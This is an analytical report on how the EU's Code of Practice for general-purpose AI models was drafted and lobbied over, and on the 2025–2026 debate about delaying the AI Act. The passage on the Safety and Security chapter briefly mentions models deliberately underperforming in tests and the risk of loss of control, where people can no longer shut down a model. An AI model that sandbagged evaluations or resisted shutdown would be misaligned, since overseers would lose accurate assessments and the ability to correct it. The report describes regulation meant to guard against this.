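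The study also looked at ties between AI developers and the three consultants that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Another consultant belonged to Accenture, which works with most of the large American developers, and the third, the think tank CEPS, had those companies among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. This is probably the weakest part of the study, since the consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised comments.

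The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had engaged "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept because the Commission had advertised "dedicated workshops" for model providers in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. It could have defended the workshops instead, since only developers could say whether a measure would work inside their companies, and a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been useless. Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true of the number of participants.

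Better access does not prove influence. That depends on what happened to the text, and the record there is mixed.

### Which risks must a developer assess?

The first draft listed six systemic risks. It counted discrimination among them only if it was "large-scale" and "illegal". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to both qualifiers. CDT (2024) argued that "large-scale" could lower the priority of discrimination against small minorities, even though the right to non-discrimination exists to protect minorities, and that "illegal" relied on law whose application to AI models was still unclear.

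In the second draft, the chairs split the risks into two groups. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* lists five that developers would have to treat as systemic, namely cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, and loss of human oversight. Developers would only have to consider the other risks, such as invasions of privacy and failures of infrastructure. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft then asked governments, in identical words, to move discrimination to the second group. The chairs moved it in the third draft, so developers would need to look at discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and if the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

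The drafters' reason was that other laws, including data-protection law and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, dealt with such risks better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputed this. The hiring firm from the earlier sections illustrates the problem, since it must check its tool for bias but cannot retrain the model. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argued that the Act requires developers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties it gives to others. It added that this was feasible because the engineering consortium MLCommons had already drawn up a list of hazards for general-purpose models.

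The companies had a stronger argument based on the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. GPT-3 was biased against Muslims in 2020, and it would fall far below the upper tier today. If weak models discriminate as much as strong ones do, the risk isn't specific to the strong ones. CDT replied with research suggesting that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of an American dialect even while understanding them better. That is a good answer for some kinds of bias. It doesn't show that discrimination in general belongs on a list of risks for the most advanced models, but it makes discrimination harder to leave out altogether.

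Eight current and former MEPs wrote to Virkkunen to express their "great concern", and Reporters Without Borders, which had wanted more attention to deepfakes and propaganda, walked out of the process. *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, also criticised the choice of compulsory risks, but for a different reason. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate problems instead of predicting the state of the technology years ahead.

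The final text has four compulsory risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Discrimination did not return to this list, but calling it optional goes too far. The final chapter, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires every signatory to list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The signatory then decides for itself which of the risks it has listed are systemic for its model.

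The four remaining risks are roughly the ones that safety advocates worry about most. Some critics attribute this to the AI Office being influenced by effective altruism, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risk. But it was Google and Microsoft that asked for discrimination to be removed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute was then complaining, alongside the rights groups, that the Commission's approach was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

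### Who should test the models?

Developers know their own models best, but they also want to sell them. The second draft would therefore have required a developer to have outside experts assess certain risks before release, unless it had the expertise to do the work itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. A developer that searched in good faith but found nobody qualified could have relied on its own tests and explained why.

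The chairs reported in that draft that some participants wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers said there were too few qualified assessors and that the measure might become a system of official approval before release. The chairs answered that developers would hand over the assessment results only when they released the model, and could disagree with those results.

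In its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google argued that compulsory outside assessment contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. Google Germany sent this paper to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister). A month earlier, it had sent the economy ministry a 102-page paper.

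Google also complained that the Code was reviving ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected". The complaint was fair on outside assessment, since negotiators had dropped the independent audits once planned for the top tier. The chairs relied on a recital that mentions outside testing only as an alternative to internal testing.

The requirement survived anyway, and in one respect it became firmer. Under the final chapter, independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. One applies when a search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody suitable. In that case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

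The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer may compare it with any model that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the developer knows enough about the older model and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is generous to older models, which may never have been fully assessed. But the exception does not cover models that are materially more dangerous than their predecessors, for which outside testing matters most.

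### Copyright

Copyright was the most contested issue. BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter because it concerned how developers collect their data. Someone at an AI governance non-profit told the campaigners that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

The second draft had 11 copyright measures. Developers would have had to avoid well-known piracy sites and respect robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what crawlers may copy. They would also have had to seek assurances that any dataset they acquired from others was lawful and, if the assurances were inadequate, examine a random sample of it. Google and Microsoft said that such measures would "reverse the burden of proof". Google also objected to rules that covered training outside the EU, and wanted the duties limited to "reasonable efforts".

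In the third draft, the chairs cut the measures to six. The check on acquired datasets became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Under the second draft, developers already had to make only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" and were explicitly not required to check datasets work by work, so the change was smaller than the large concession to companies that Corporate Europe Observatory describes. Authors lost more from the removal of the random sample, which might have revealed a collection of pirated books even to a developer that preferred not to look for one.

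The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and biased towards industry. Nina George, the council's honorary president, said that without a list of the titles used in training, authors could neither complain nor check whether developers had respected their opt-outs. Her objection applied to the Act as much as to the Code, since legislators had asked only for a summary of training data.

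According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that follow the final chapter must:

- crawl only content that they can lawfully access;
- respect machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt;
- avoid sites that authorities have flagged for infringement;
- limit infringing output by technical means and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
- give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

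The ban on infringing uses, which the third draft had weakened, came back. The measure on datasets acquired from others disappeared completely.

### Duties beyond the Act

Meta told officials in early 2025 that the second draft was "regulatory overreach". Some of the companies' complaints of overreach were about the Act itself rather than the code. Google, for example, objected to giving exact parameter counts and energy figures, but an annex to the Act already requires the number of parameters, the computing resources and the energy consumption. The drafters did go beyond the Act by also asking for the location of the hardware, the sources of its electricity and the resulting emissions.

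The drafters gave way on other points. They dropped the performance indicators, which Google had said would distract companies from real safety work. Signatories must now review their risk plans once a year instead of every six months, or sooner if something important changes. The drafters also reduced a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers to an example of a "healthy risk culture". Developers need to publish summaries of their safety reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

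The United States government also objected in late April 2025. In a letter to the Commission, its mission to the EU called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in applying the Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Kroet that the letter had arrived. In February, Vice-President JD Vance had warned in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and President Trump had threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. The third draft came out six weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot explain the concessions in that draft. It may have had some effect on the final version, but the main safety commitments remained.

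European industry wanted changes too. In April, digital trade associations appealed for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text (*A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025)). Bitkom (2025) found the final version simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but still thought the testing duties too broad and vague. CCIA, a technology trade association, said the code imposed a "disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

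### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are meant for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Transparency chapter consists mainly of a form on which developers record the information the Act requires. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, is only for providers in the upper tier.

Suppose a company's new model writes software better than any other on sale. Cyberattacks are one of the risks the Code requires the company to assess. It first writes a framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk, in which it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its models have not reached. At a lower level, a model might help a beginner carry out known attacks, while at a higher level it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended networks by itself. The company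 describes the safeguards it would need at each level and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest level reached so far. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

During training, the company runs quick tests at preset points, such as after a certain amount of computation. Before release, it carries out a full assessment. It imagines how the harm could happen, perhaps with a criminal gang using the model to attack hospitals. Its testers then try to draw out the model's full capabilities, using at least as much skill as the gang could. They need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming in tests. The drafters considered 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Because this model is more capable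 than earlier ones, independent evaluators must test it too.

When the version without safeguards reaches the higher level, the company may release the model only if the safeguards hold up against people who try to defeat them and there is a margin for error. Otherwise it must restrict or postpone the release, improve the safeguards and assess the model again. The Code sets no numerical limit on risk. The company decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify that decision to the AI Office.

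The company puts the justification in a report that it must normally give the AI Office by the day of release. The report includes the test results, the outside evaluators' reports where available, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company does not have to wait for approval, so the licensing system that developers feared did not come about.

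The provider must also protect the model from theft. Its security should at least withstand about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Models less capable than one anyone can already download are exempt.

After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives independent researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, or normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company updates its report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

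| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A month after the Code appeared, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a sample framework with blanks for companies to fill in. Large developers such as Google and Meta already had policies of this kind, so for them much of the chapter turned existing promises into ones a regulator could check.

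In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier for developers to contest their classification, or apply the rules only to risks from the most advanced capabilities. This request suggests that they were not trying to regulate as many companies as possible. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

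### Who signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the official list had shrunk to 21. It included most of the leading American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. DeepSeek was not on the list.

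Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose objections had nearly defeated the model rules in 2023, both signed the whole Code. Signing committed Aleph Alpha to little, since its published models were far below the threshold for the safety chapter. Mistral had more to lose because it aimed to build more powerful models. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued earlier in 2025 that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. He still joined other European executives in July in asking for a delay to the Act.

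Google signed the Code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the final version was better than the drafts but that departures from EU copyright law and slower approvals could still hold Europe back, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Its choice suggests that safety advocates' demands were not what developers found intolerable.

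Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. This was consistent with what Meta had told officials about the second draft, although the drafters had since removed several things that developers disliked. Meta's refusal mattered because its largest Llama model was above the compute threshold and anyone could download it, which made its safeguards easy to remove.

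## Who called for delay in 2025, and on what grounds?

In 2025 several governments, about 80 company leaders and investors, and Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act. A group of large European companies and the Czech government wanted to delay both the model rules and the rules for high-risk systems, while Draghi and an association of small technology firms wanted to delay only the high-risk rules. Their best argument was that companies had no technical standards to follow. This was a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but a much weaker reason to postpone the model rules after the Commission published the Code of Practice in July.

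### Draghi's report and the Paris summit

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had asked Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, for a strategy to make the EU economy more competitive. His report, *The future of European competitiveness*, appeared in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. On AI, Draghi recommended more public computing power for start-ups and a plan for ten industries, from cars to healthcare, that would exempt participating companies from some rules when they experimented with AI.

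Draghi also criticised the Act. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the ambition behind it and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI. He proposed simplifying the rules and removing the overlaps, not postponing them. *Draghi's report signal a less safety-focused European Union*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his objection to the model rules' compute threshold, "which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". The objection is odd because legislators had chosen the threshold so that the best models would exceed it.

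At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He also wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions, The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025) reported. Vance attacked European technology rules in general but did not ask the EU to postpone any particular part of the AI Act.

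Von der Leyen promised at the summit to cut red tape. That same evening, the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive from its plans for the year, as Lazaro Cabrera (2025) recounts in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people to win compensation for harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the damage. That might have helped a job applicant whom the twelve-person firm's hiring tool had wrongly marked down.

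The Commission's official reason for the withdrawal was that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. The timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to Vance, but the Commission cannot have rewritten its annual work programme in an afternoon. Pressure from Washington in the preceding weeks may have played a part.

### Governments ask for a pause

Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, put a delay on the agenda for EU ministers on 6 June. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* that Poland wanted to postpone the start dates of the Act and other digital laws wherever technical standards were missing. The EU had recently done the same for its corporate sustainability laws, an approach known as "stop the clock". DLA Piper (2025) wrote that Poland's ideas reportedly also included wider exemptions for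 small firms.

The ministers disagreed about how much to delay. Jan Kavalírek, a Czech deputy minister, wanted a two-year delay for all rules that did not yet apply, which then included the model rules. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, supported simpler rules but said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not rule out postponing "some parts" of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. But she complained that talk of a delay had made companies less willing to engage with the process, according to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

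Later that month Sweden's Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reported that he told the Swedish parliament it was "confusing" to bring the Act into force without common standards. In July he wrote to von der Leyen asking for a grace period (MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025)). Kristersson spoke of the Act as a whole, but his objection about missing standards applies most directly to the high-risk rules.

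### Two letters and a refusal

Kristersson's stand inspired Johannes Schildt, a Swedish health-technology entrepreneur, to draft an open letter within days. Close to 30 founders and investors signed it, including Anton Osika, a co-founder of the AI coding company Lovable. They called the planned rollout a "rushed ticking time bomb" (Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025)). They wanted to pause the whole Act until the law was clear, citing the late Code of Practice as an example of what was missing (MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025)). CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, made a similar demand. Its senior vice-president told Reuters, in a report carried by KFGO, that "critical parts" of the Act were still missing just weeks before the rules began to apply.

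The more influential letter came on 3 July, from about 50 leaders of European companies and trade associations. They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition that the American venture-capital firm General Catalyst had brought together, BeBeez reported. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" but did not reject the Act's principles. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* quotes them as saying the pause should cover both the obligations for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due in less than a month.

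Only a few of the signatories trained large models. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* gives the full list, which includes Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but also Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the toy maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker. Companies outside the AI industry mostly use other developers' models, so postponing the model rules would have meant waiting two more years for information that developers would soon have had to give them. The German AI Association also signed, although it had warned in November 2023 that its members faced an unmanageable liability risk without proper documentation of models. It may have thought that simpler rules were worth the wait. Still, the letter is poor evidence that companies using the big developers' models objected to the model rules themselves.

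The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", because the deadlines were set in law (IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). This was less a matter of principle than it sounded, because only a new law could change the dates, and Parliament and the Council could hardly have passed one before 2 August. The Commission had also said that "all options" remained open for the digital simplification package it was preparing for later in the year, and Virkkunen still planned to decide by the end of August whether to postpone the high-risk rules.

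The Commission published the Code six days after the refusal, and the model duties began to apply on schedule. After that, delaying them would have meant suspending rules already in force.

### Draghi's speech and the autumn

On 16 September, a year after his report, Draghi told a conference in Brussels that the Act was "another source of uncertainty". He wanted to pause only its next stage, covering high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said the first bans had "landed without major complications", and that codes of practice signed by most major developers, together with the Commission's guidelines, had "clarified responsibilities" (Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*).

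The coverage left out much of this. Kroet and Genovese (2025) opened their Euronews report by saying that Draghi wanted to pause "the EU rules on AI". Erixon's essay for the think tank ECIPE, *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, also listed Draghi among those who wanted to pause the Act, without mentioning the limit.

Draghi said that enforcement of the model rules should rest on "ex post assessment" and judge models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. Taken literally, that conflicts with the Code, which makes developers of the most capable models assess risks before release. But he did not ask the EU to postpone those duties.

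Denmark took over the Council presidency in July. In a note of 23 September it asked the other governments whether late standards could justify a pause, and they were divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. One option under discussion was to delay enforcement of the high-risk rules by up to a year (SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025)). On 10 October the Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause because the standards for high-risk systems were late. She asked "what's the point?" if companies couldn't comply (Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

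### Who wanted what delayed

| Who, and when | Model rules? | High-risk rules? | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draghi's report, September 2024 | No | No | He wanted simpler rules, not later ones |
| US mission to the EU, April 2025 | Apparently | Apparently | A pause in applying the Act |
| Poland, June 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Until technical standards exist |
| Czechia, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Two years |
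| CCIA Europe, June 2025 | Yes | Apparently | Until companies have had time to prepare |
| Sweden, June and July 2025 | Unclear | Yes | A grace period |
| Start-ups and investors, 30 June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Until the law is clear |
| European companies, 3 July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Two years |
| Draghi's speech, 16 September 2025 | No | Yes | Until the drawbacks are better understood |
| Denmark, October 2025 | No | Yes | Not specified |
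| European DIGITAL SME Alliance, undated | No | Yes | At least until August 2027 |

Poland's position on the model rules is unclear. Its condition could have covered them, since no European standard for models existed, but its note stressed high-risk uses. The governments and companies that clearly wanted the model rules delayed all asked before the Code came out on 10 July. Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the Commission's drafting of the Act, still wanted to halt the whole law in September, but by then most of the pressure for delay concerned the high-risk rules.

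### The missing standards

The Act requires the twelve-person hiring firm to make its tool accurate and to check its data for bias, but doesn't specify how many errors are too many or which test for bias is good enough. A harmonised standard would settle such questions. Without one, the firm has to decide for itself and hope that the authorities agree.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, gave the most detailed evidence that preparations were running late. Its open letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, reported that standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 standards the Act needed, and that nearly half would probably not be ready by August 2026. Only eight of the 27 member states had named the authorities that would supervise the market, and only one had a working sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.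 The Alliance wanted the high-risk rules to start in August 2027 at the earliest, and at least six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready.

Opponents of a delay accepted that the standards were late but blamed the industry. On 9 July 2025, in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act*, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote that companies asking for more time were "mainly responsible" for holding up the standards. They are probably partly right, since large companies have the staff to sit on standards committees. But the hiring firm is not on any committee, and it would suffer most from the gap.

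The charge against industry is a better argument against the proposal by Poland and the Alliance to tie the start date to the standards. Companies that help write the standards have little reason to hurry if they also gain from a delay. A fixed new date would have avoided that problem.

None of this supports delaying the model rules for two years. The Code that developers were waiting for came uncomfortably late, and the start-ups had a fair complaint in June. But developers had the Code before their duties began, and they had another year to adjust before the Commission could start fining them in August 2026.

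### Small firms and overlapping laws

Nearly everyone who wanted a delay mentioned small firms. Julia Elf, a health-technology entrepreneur, told Sifted that bigger companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff, while start-ups might move elsewhere or lose investors. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia worried that countries would enforce the rules differently.

The best evidence on what companies were struggling with comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025). The researchers interviewed 15 companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. Several companies said they avoided high-risk products because of the Act, even when this meant giving up business. The head of a medical-technology firm said a start-up making such products had to hire a regulatory officer "from day one".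 The researchers chose participants to cover a wide range of views, so the interviews are good evidence of what worries companies, but they can't show how common the problems are or how much compliance costs.

Some of the small firms' difficulties were also reasons to keep the model rules on schedule. A legal-technology company told the researchers that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, which made it very hard to comply in high-risk uses. The forklift maker Jungheinrich described a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a provider does not know how its customer will use the system. The hiring firm has had both problems since the Slovenian draft of 2021. It would benefit from two more years to comply, but not from letting its supplier withhold the documentation for that long.

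Companies' most specific complaints were about overlap with other laws. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90 per cent with German rules on risk management in banks. Hacker and colleagues also noted that the EU's medical-device law requires clinical evidence before a product receives its CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, while the AI Act seems to require the mark first. They concluded that companies struggled more with how EU laws fit together than with the AI Act itself. A study for the European Parliament that same month similarly found that the laws were well targeted individually but complicated in combination.

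Lazaro Cabrera, who works for the digital-rights group CDT Europe, thought such complaints exaggerated, because the Act already sets out how several of its duties relate to the GDPR and the Commission was preparing guidelines on the rest. She is right about at least one of them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance told the researchers that privacy law made it hard to test for discrimination, since the tests require sensitive data. The hiring firm would need to know or guess applicants' religion to check whether its tool gives Muslims lower scores. But the Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

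The medical-device and banking examples are harder to dismiss. Guidelines can't resolve a contradiction between two laws, but neither can a delay alone. The overlap justified amending the Act, but it justified a delay only if legislators needed the time to amend it. Nearly all the examples concerned high-risk systems.

### The gap with the United States and China

Draghi's 2024 report found that 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups went to American companies, 17 per cent to Chinese companies and 6 per cent to EU companies, ANSA (2024) reported. That gap opened before any part of the Act applied, so the Act could have contributed only by making investors nervous in advance, which the interviews suggest sometimes happened.

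Some of that nervousness rested on a misunderstanding of the law. Silicon Continent's essay describes an American entrepreneur who said he would stay out of Europe because his AI tutor, which adapts lessons to each child, would soon be illegal there. But the Act treats such a tutor as high-risk, so he could sell it if he met the requirements. The Act bans such a tutor only from reading pupils' emotions, and that ban had applied since February 2025. A delay to the high-risk rules would have given him more time to comply, but it would not have corrected his misunderstanding.

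Draghi's own speech is good evidence that the Act was a minor cause of the gap. He said that industrial electricity costs more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and that power can account for 40 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. He cited research showing that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. He also wanted a single set of company rules, so that start-ups could grow across 27 countries.

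Erixon would have preferred to cancel the Act altogether. He thought Europe was too far behind for a delay of one or two years to matter, and his "hunch" was that changing the AI Act alone would have little economic effect.

### American pressure

The United States government and American companies openly wanted a delay. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the Polish proposal on the day ministers discussed it, arguing that the Act's demands were "already penalizing developers and small businesses" (Helzer and Torres, 2025). Only the Act's bans and a general duty to train staff in using AI applied at that point, so any burden must have come mainly from preparing for later rules.

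The effect of this pressure is harder to judge. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, thinks it worked. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025. In the first half of the year, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and AI was the most common topic. SOMO adds that Draghi heard from several of these companies for his 2024 report but from only one consumer organisation. The figures are evidence of access, and SOMO is not always reliable about results. It writes that the French, German and Italian plan for self-regulation prevailed in December 2023, but the final Act made the duties for general-purpose models binding.

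The EU was also negotiating a trade deal with the United States that summer. Draghi said in September that Europe's dependence on the United States for defence was one of the reasons given for accepting the deal "largely on American terms". The AI Act's model rules still took effect on time, although they would have been the obvious part of the Act to offer as a concession, since most of the companies facing the heavier duties were American. American pressure probably helped officials who already wanted to loosen the Act, and Kai Zenner, the adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, thought that the Commission was "heavily divided". But Poland, Czechia and Sweden had their own reasons, and the standards would have been late even without American pressure.

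### The case against stopping the clock

The signatories of the July letter against a delay included the rights groups Amnesty International and EDRi, the consumer federation BEUC, and The Future Society, the think tank that had estimated how many companies the top tier would cover. They feared that a delay would open the way to deeper cuts. They pointed to the sustainability laws, which the Commission had proposed to delay and to change in ways that, in their view, removed much of the laws' purpose. The European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared those changes. The signatories also saw the loss of the AI Liability Directive as a warning.

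Lazaro Cabrera argued that even modest simplification could do harm. The Commission had said it would look first at reporting duties, which include telling authorities about serious incidents. Regulators may depend on those reports to learn about harms that a company's own checks missed.

This was a good case against rewriting the Act in a hurry, but a weaker one against a short postponement. The July letter called for full implementation without explaining how a small firm could comply in August 2026 if the standards were still missing. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, found a delay "acceptable" but warned that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needed. Zenner, whose boss had argued during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short, still wanted the EU to press on. He told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to seem ready to give up its plans after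 "a little bit of opposition".

Companies that had already prepared could also lose from a delay. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a German recruitment company, told Hacker and colleagues that firms which took the Act seriously were "at a clear disadvantage". They had to work through nearly a thousand pages of legal text, while others ignored the Act because no authority was yet enforcing it. She was not arguing against a pause, but a pause would have prolonged the disadvantage she described.

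There were milder options. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer, recalled that data-protection authorities had given companies time to adjust after the EU's top court struck down arrangements for sending personal data abroad. National authorities could have done the same with the high-risk rules without changing the law. Some civil society groups suggested a temporary moratorium for small and medium-sized firms only. That would have given the twelve-person hiring firm more time while still requiring Mercedes-Benz to comply on schedule. But applicants ranked by the small firm's tool would have waited longer for the Act's protection, with no way of knowing the firm's size.

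## What did the 2026 amendments delay, and what did they leave alone?

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months and gave existing image and text generators four more months to mark their output. It did not change any dates in the rules for general-purpose models. Legislators left those rules almost untouched, although the technology trade association CCIA had asked for looser ones at the start. The Omnibus also banned AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and widened the AI Office's powers over products that companies build on their own models.

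### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. It gave much the same reasons for a delay as companies had: the standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were many national authorities. It noted that the duties on general-purpose models already applied and left their dates unchanged.

The Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems start to apply some time after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. They would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These final dates limited how much companies could gain by letting the standards run late. Poland and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had wanted to tie the rules to the standards.

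The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". Less than four weeks later, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), its officials explained to governments why they had preferred a flexible start to simply moving the dates. Moving the dates was therefore a second policy option, and Parliament and the Council later chose it. The Commission did publish a staff paper on costs, with an initial estimate that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million.

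The officials also confirmed that no system legally counts as high-risk until the delayed classification rules apply, so rights that depend on the label have no practical effect until then. One is the right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system. A job applicant whom the twelve-person firm's hiring tool ranks last can't use that right before December 2027.

### Fixed dates and restored safeguards

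Governments wanted the delay quickly but disliked the Commission's mechanism, which set only the latest possible dates. In comments from February 2026, collected in the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty, and Denmark agreed. The Council adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Both positions made the Commission's latest possible dates the fixed dates.

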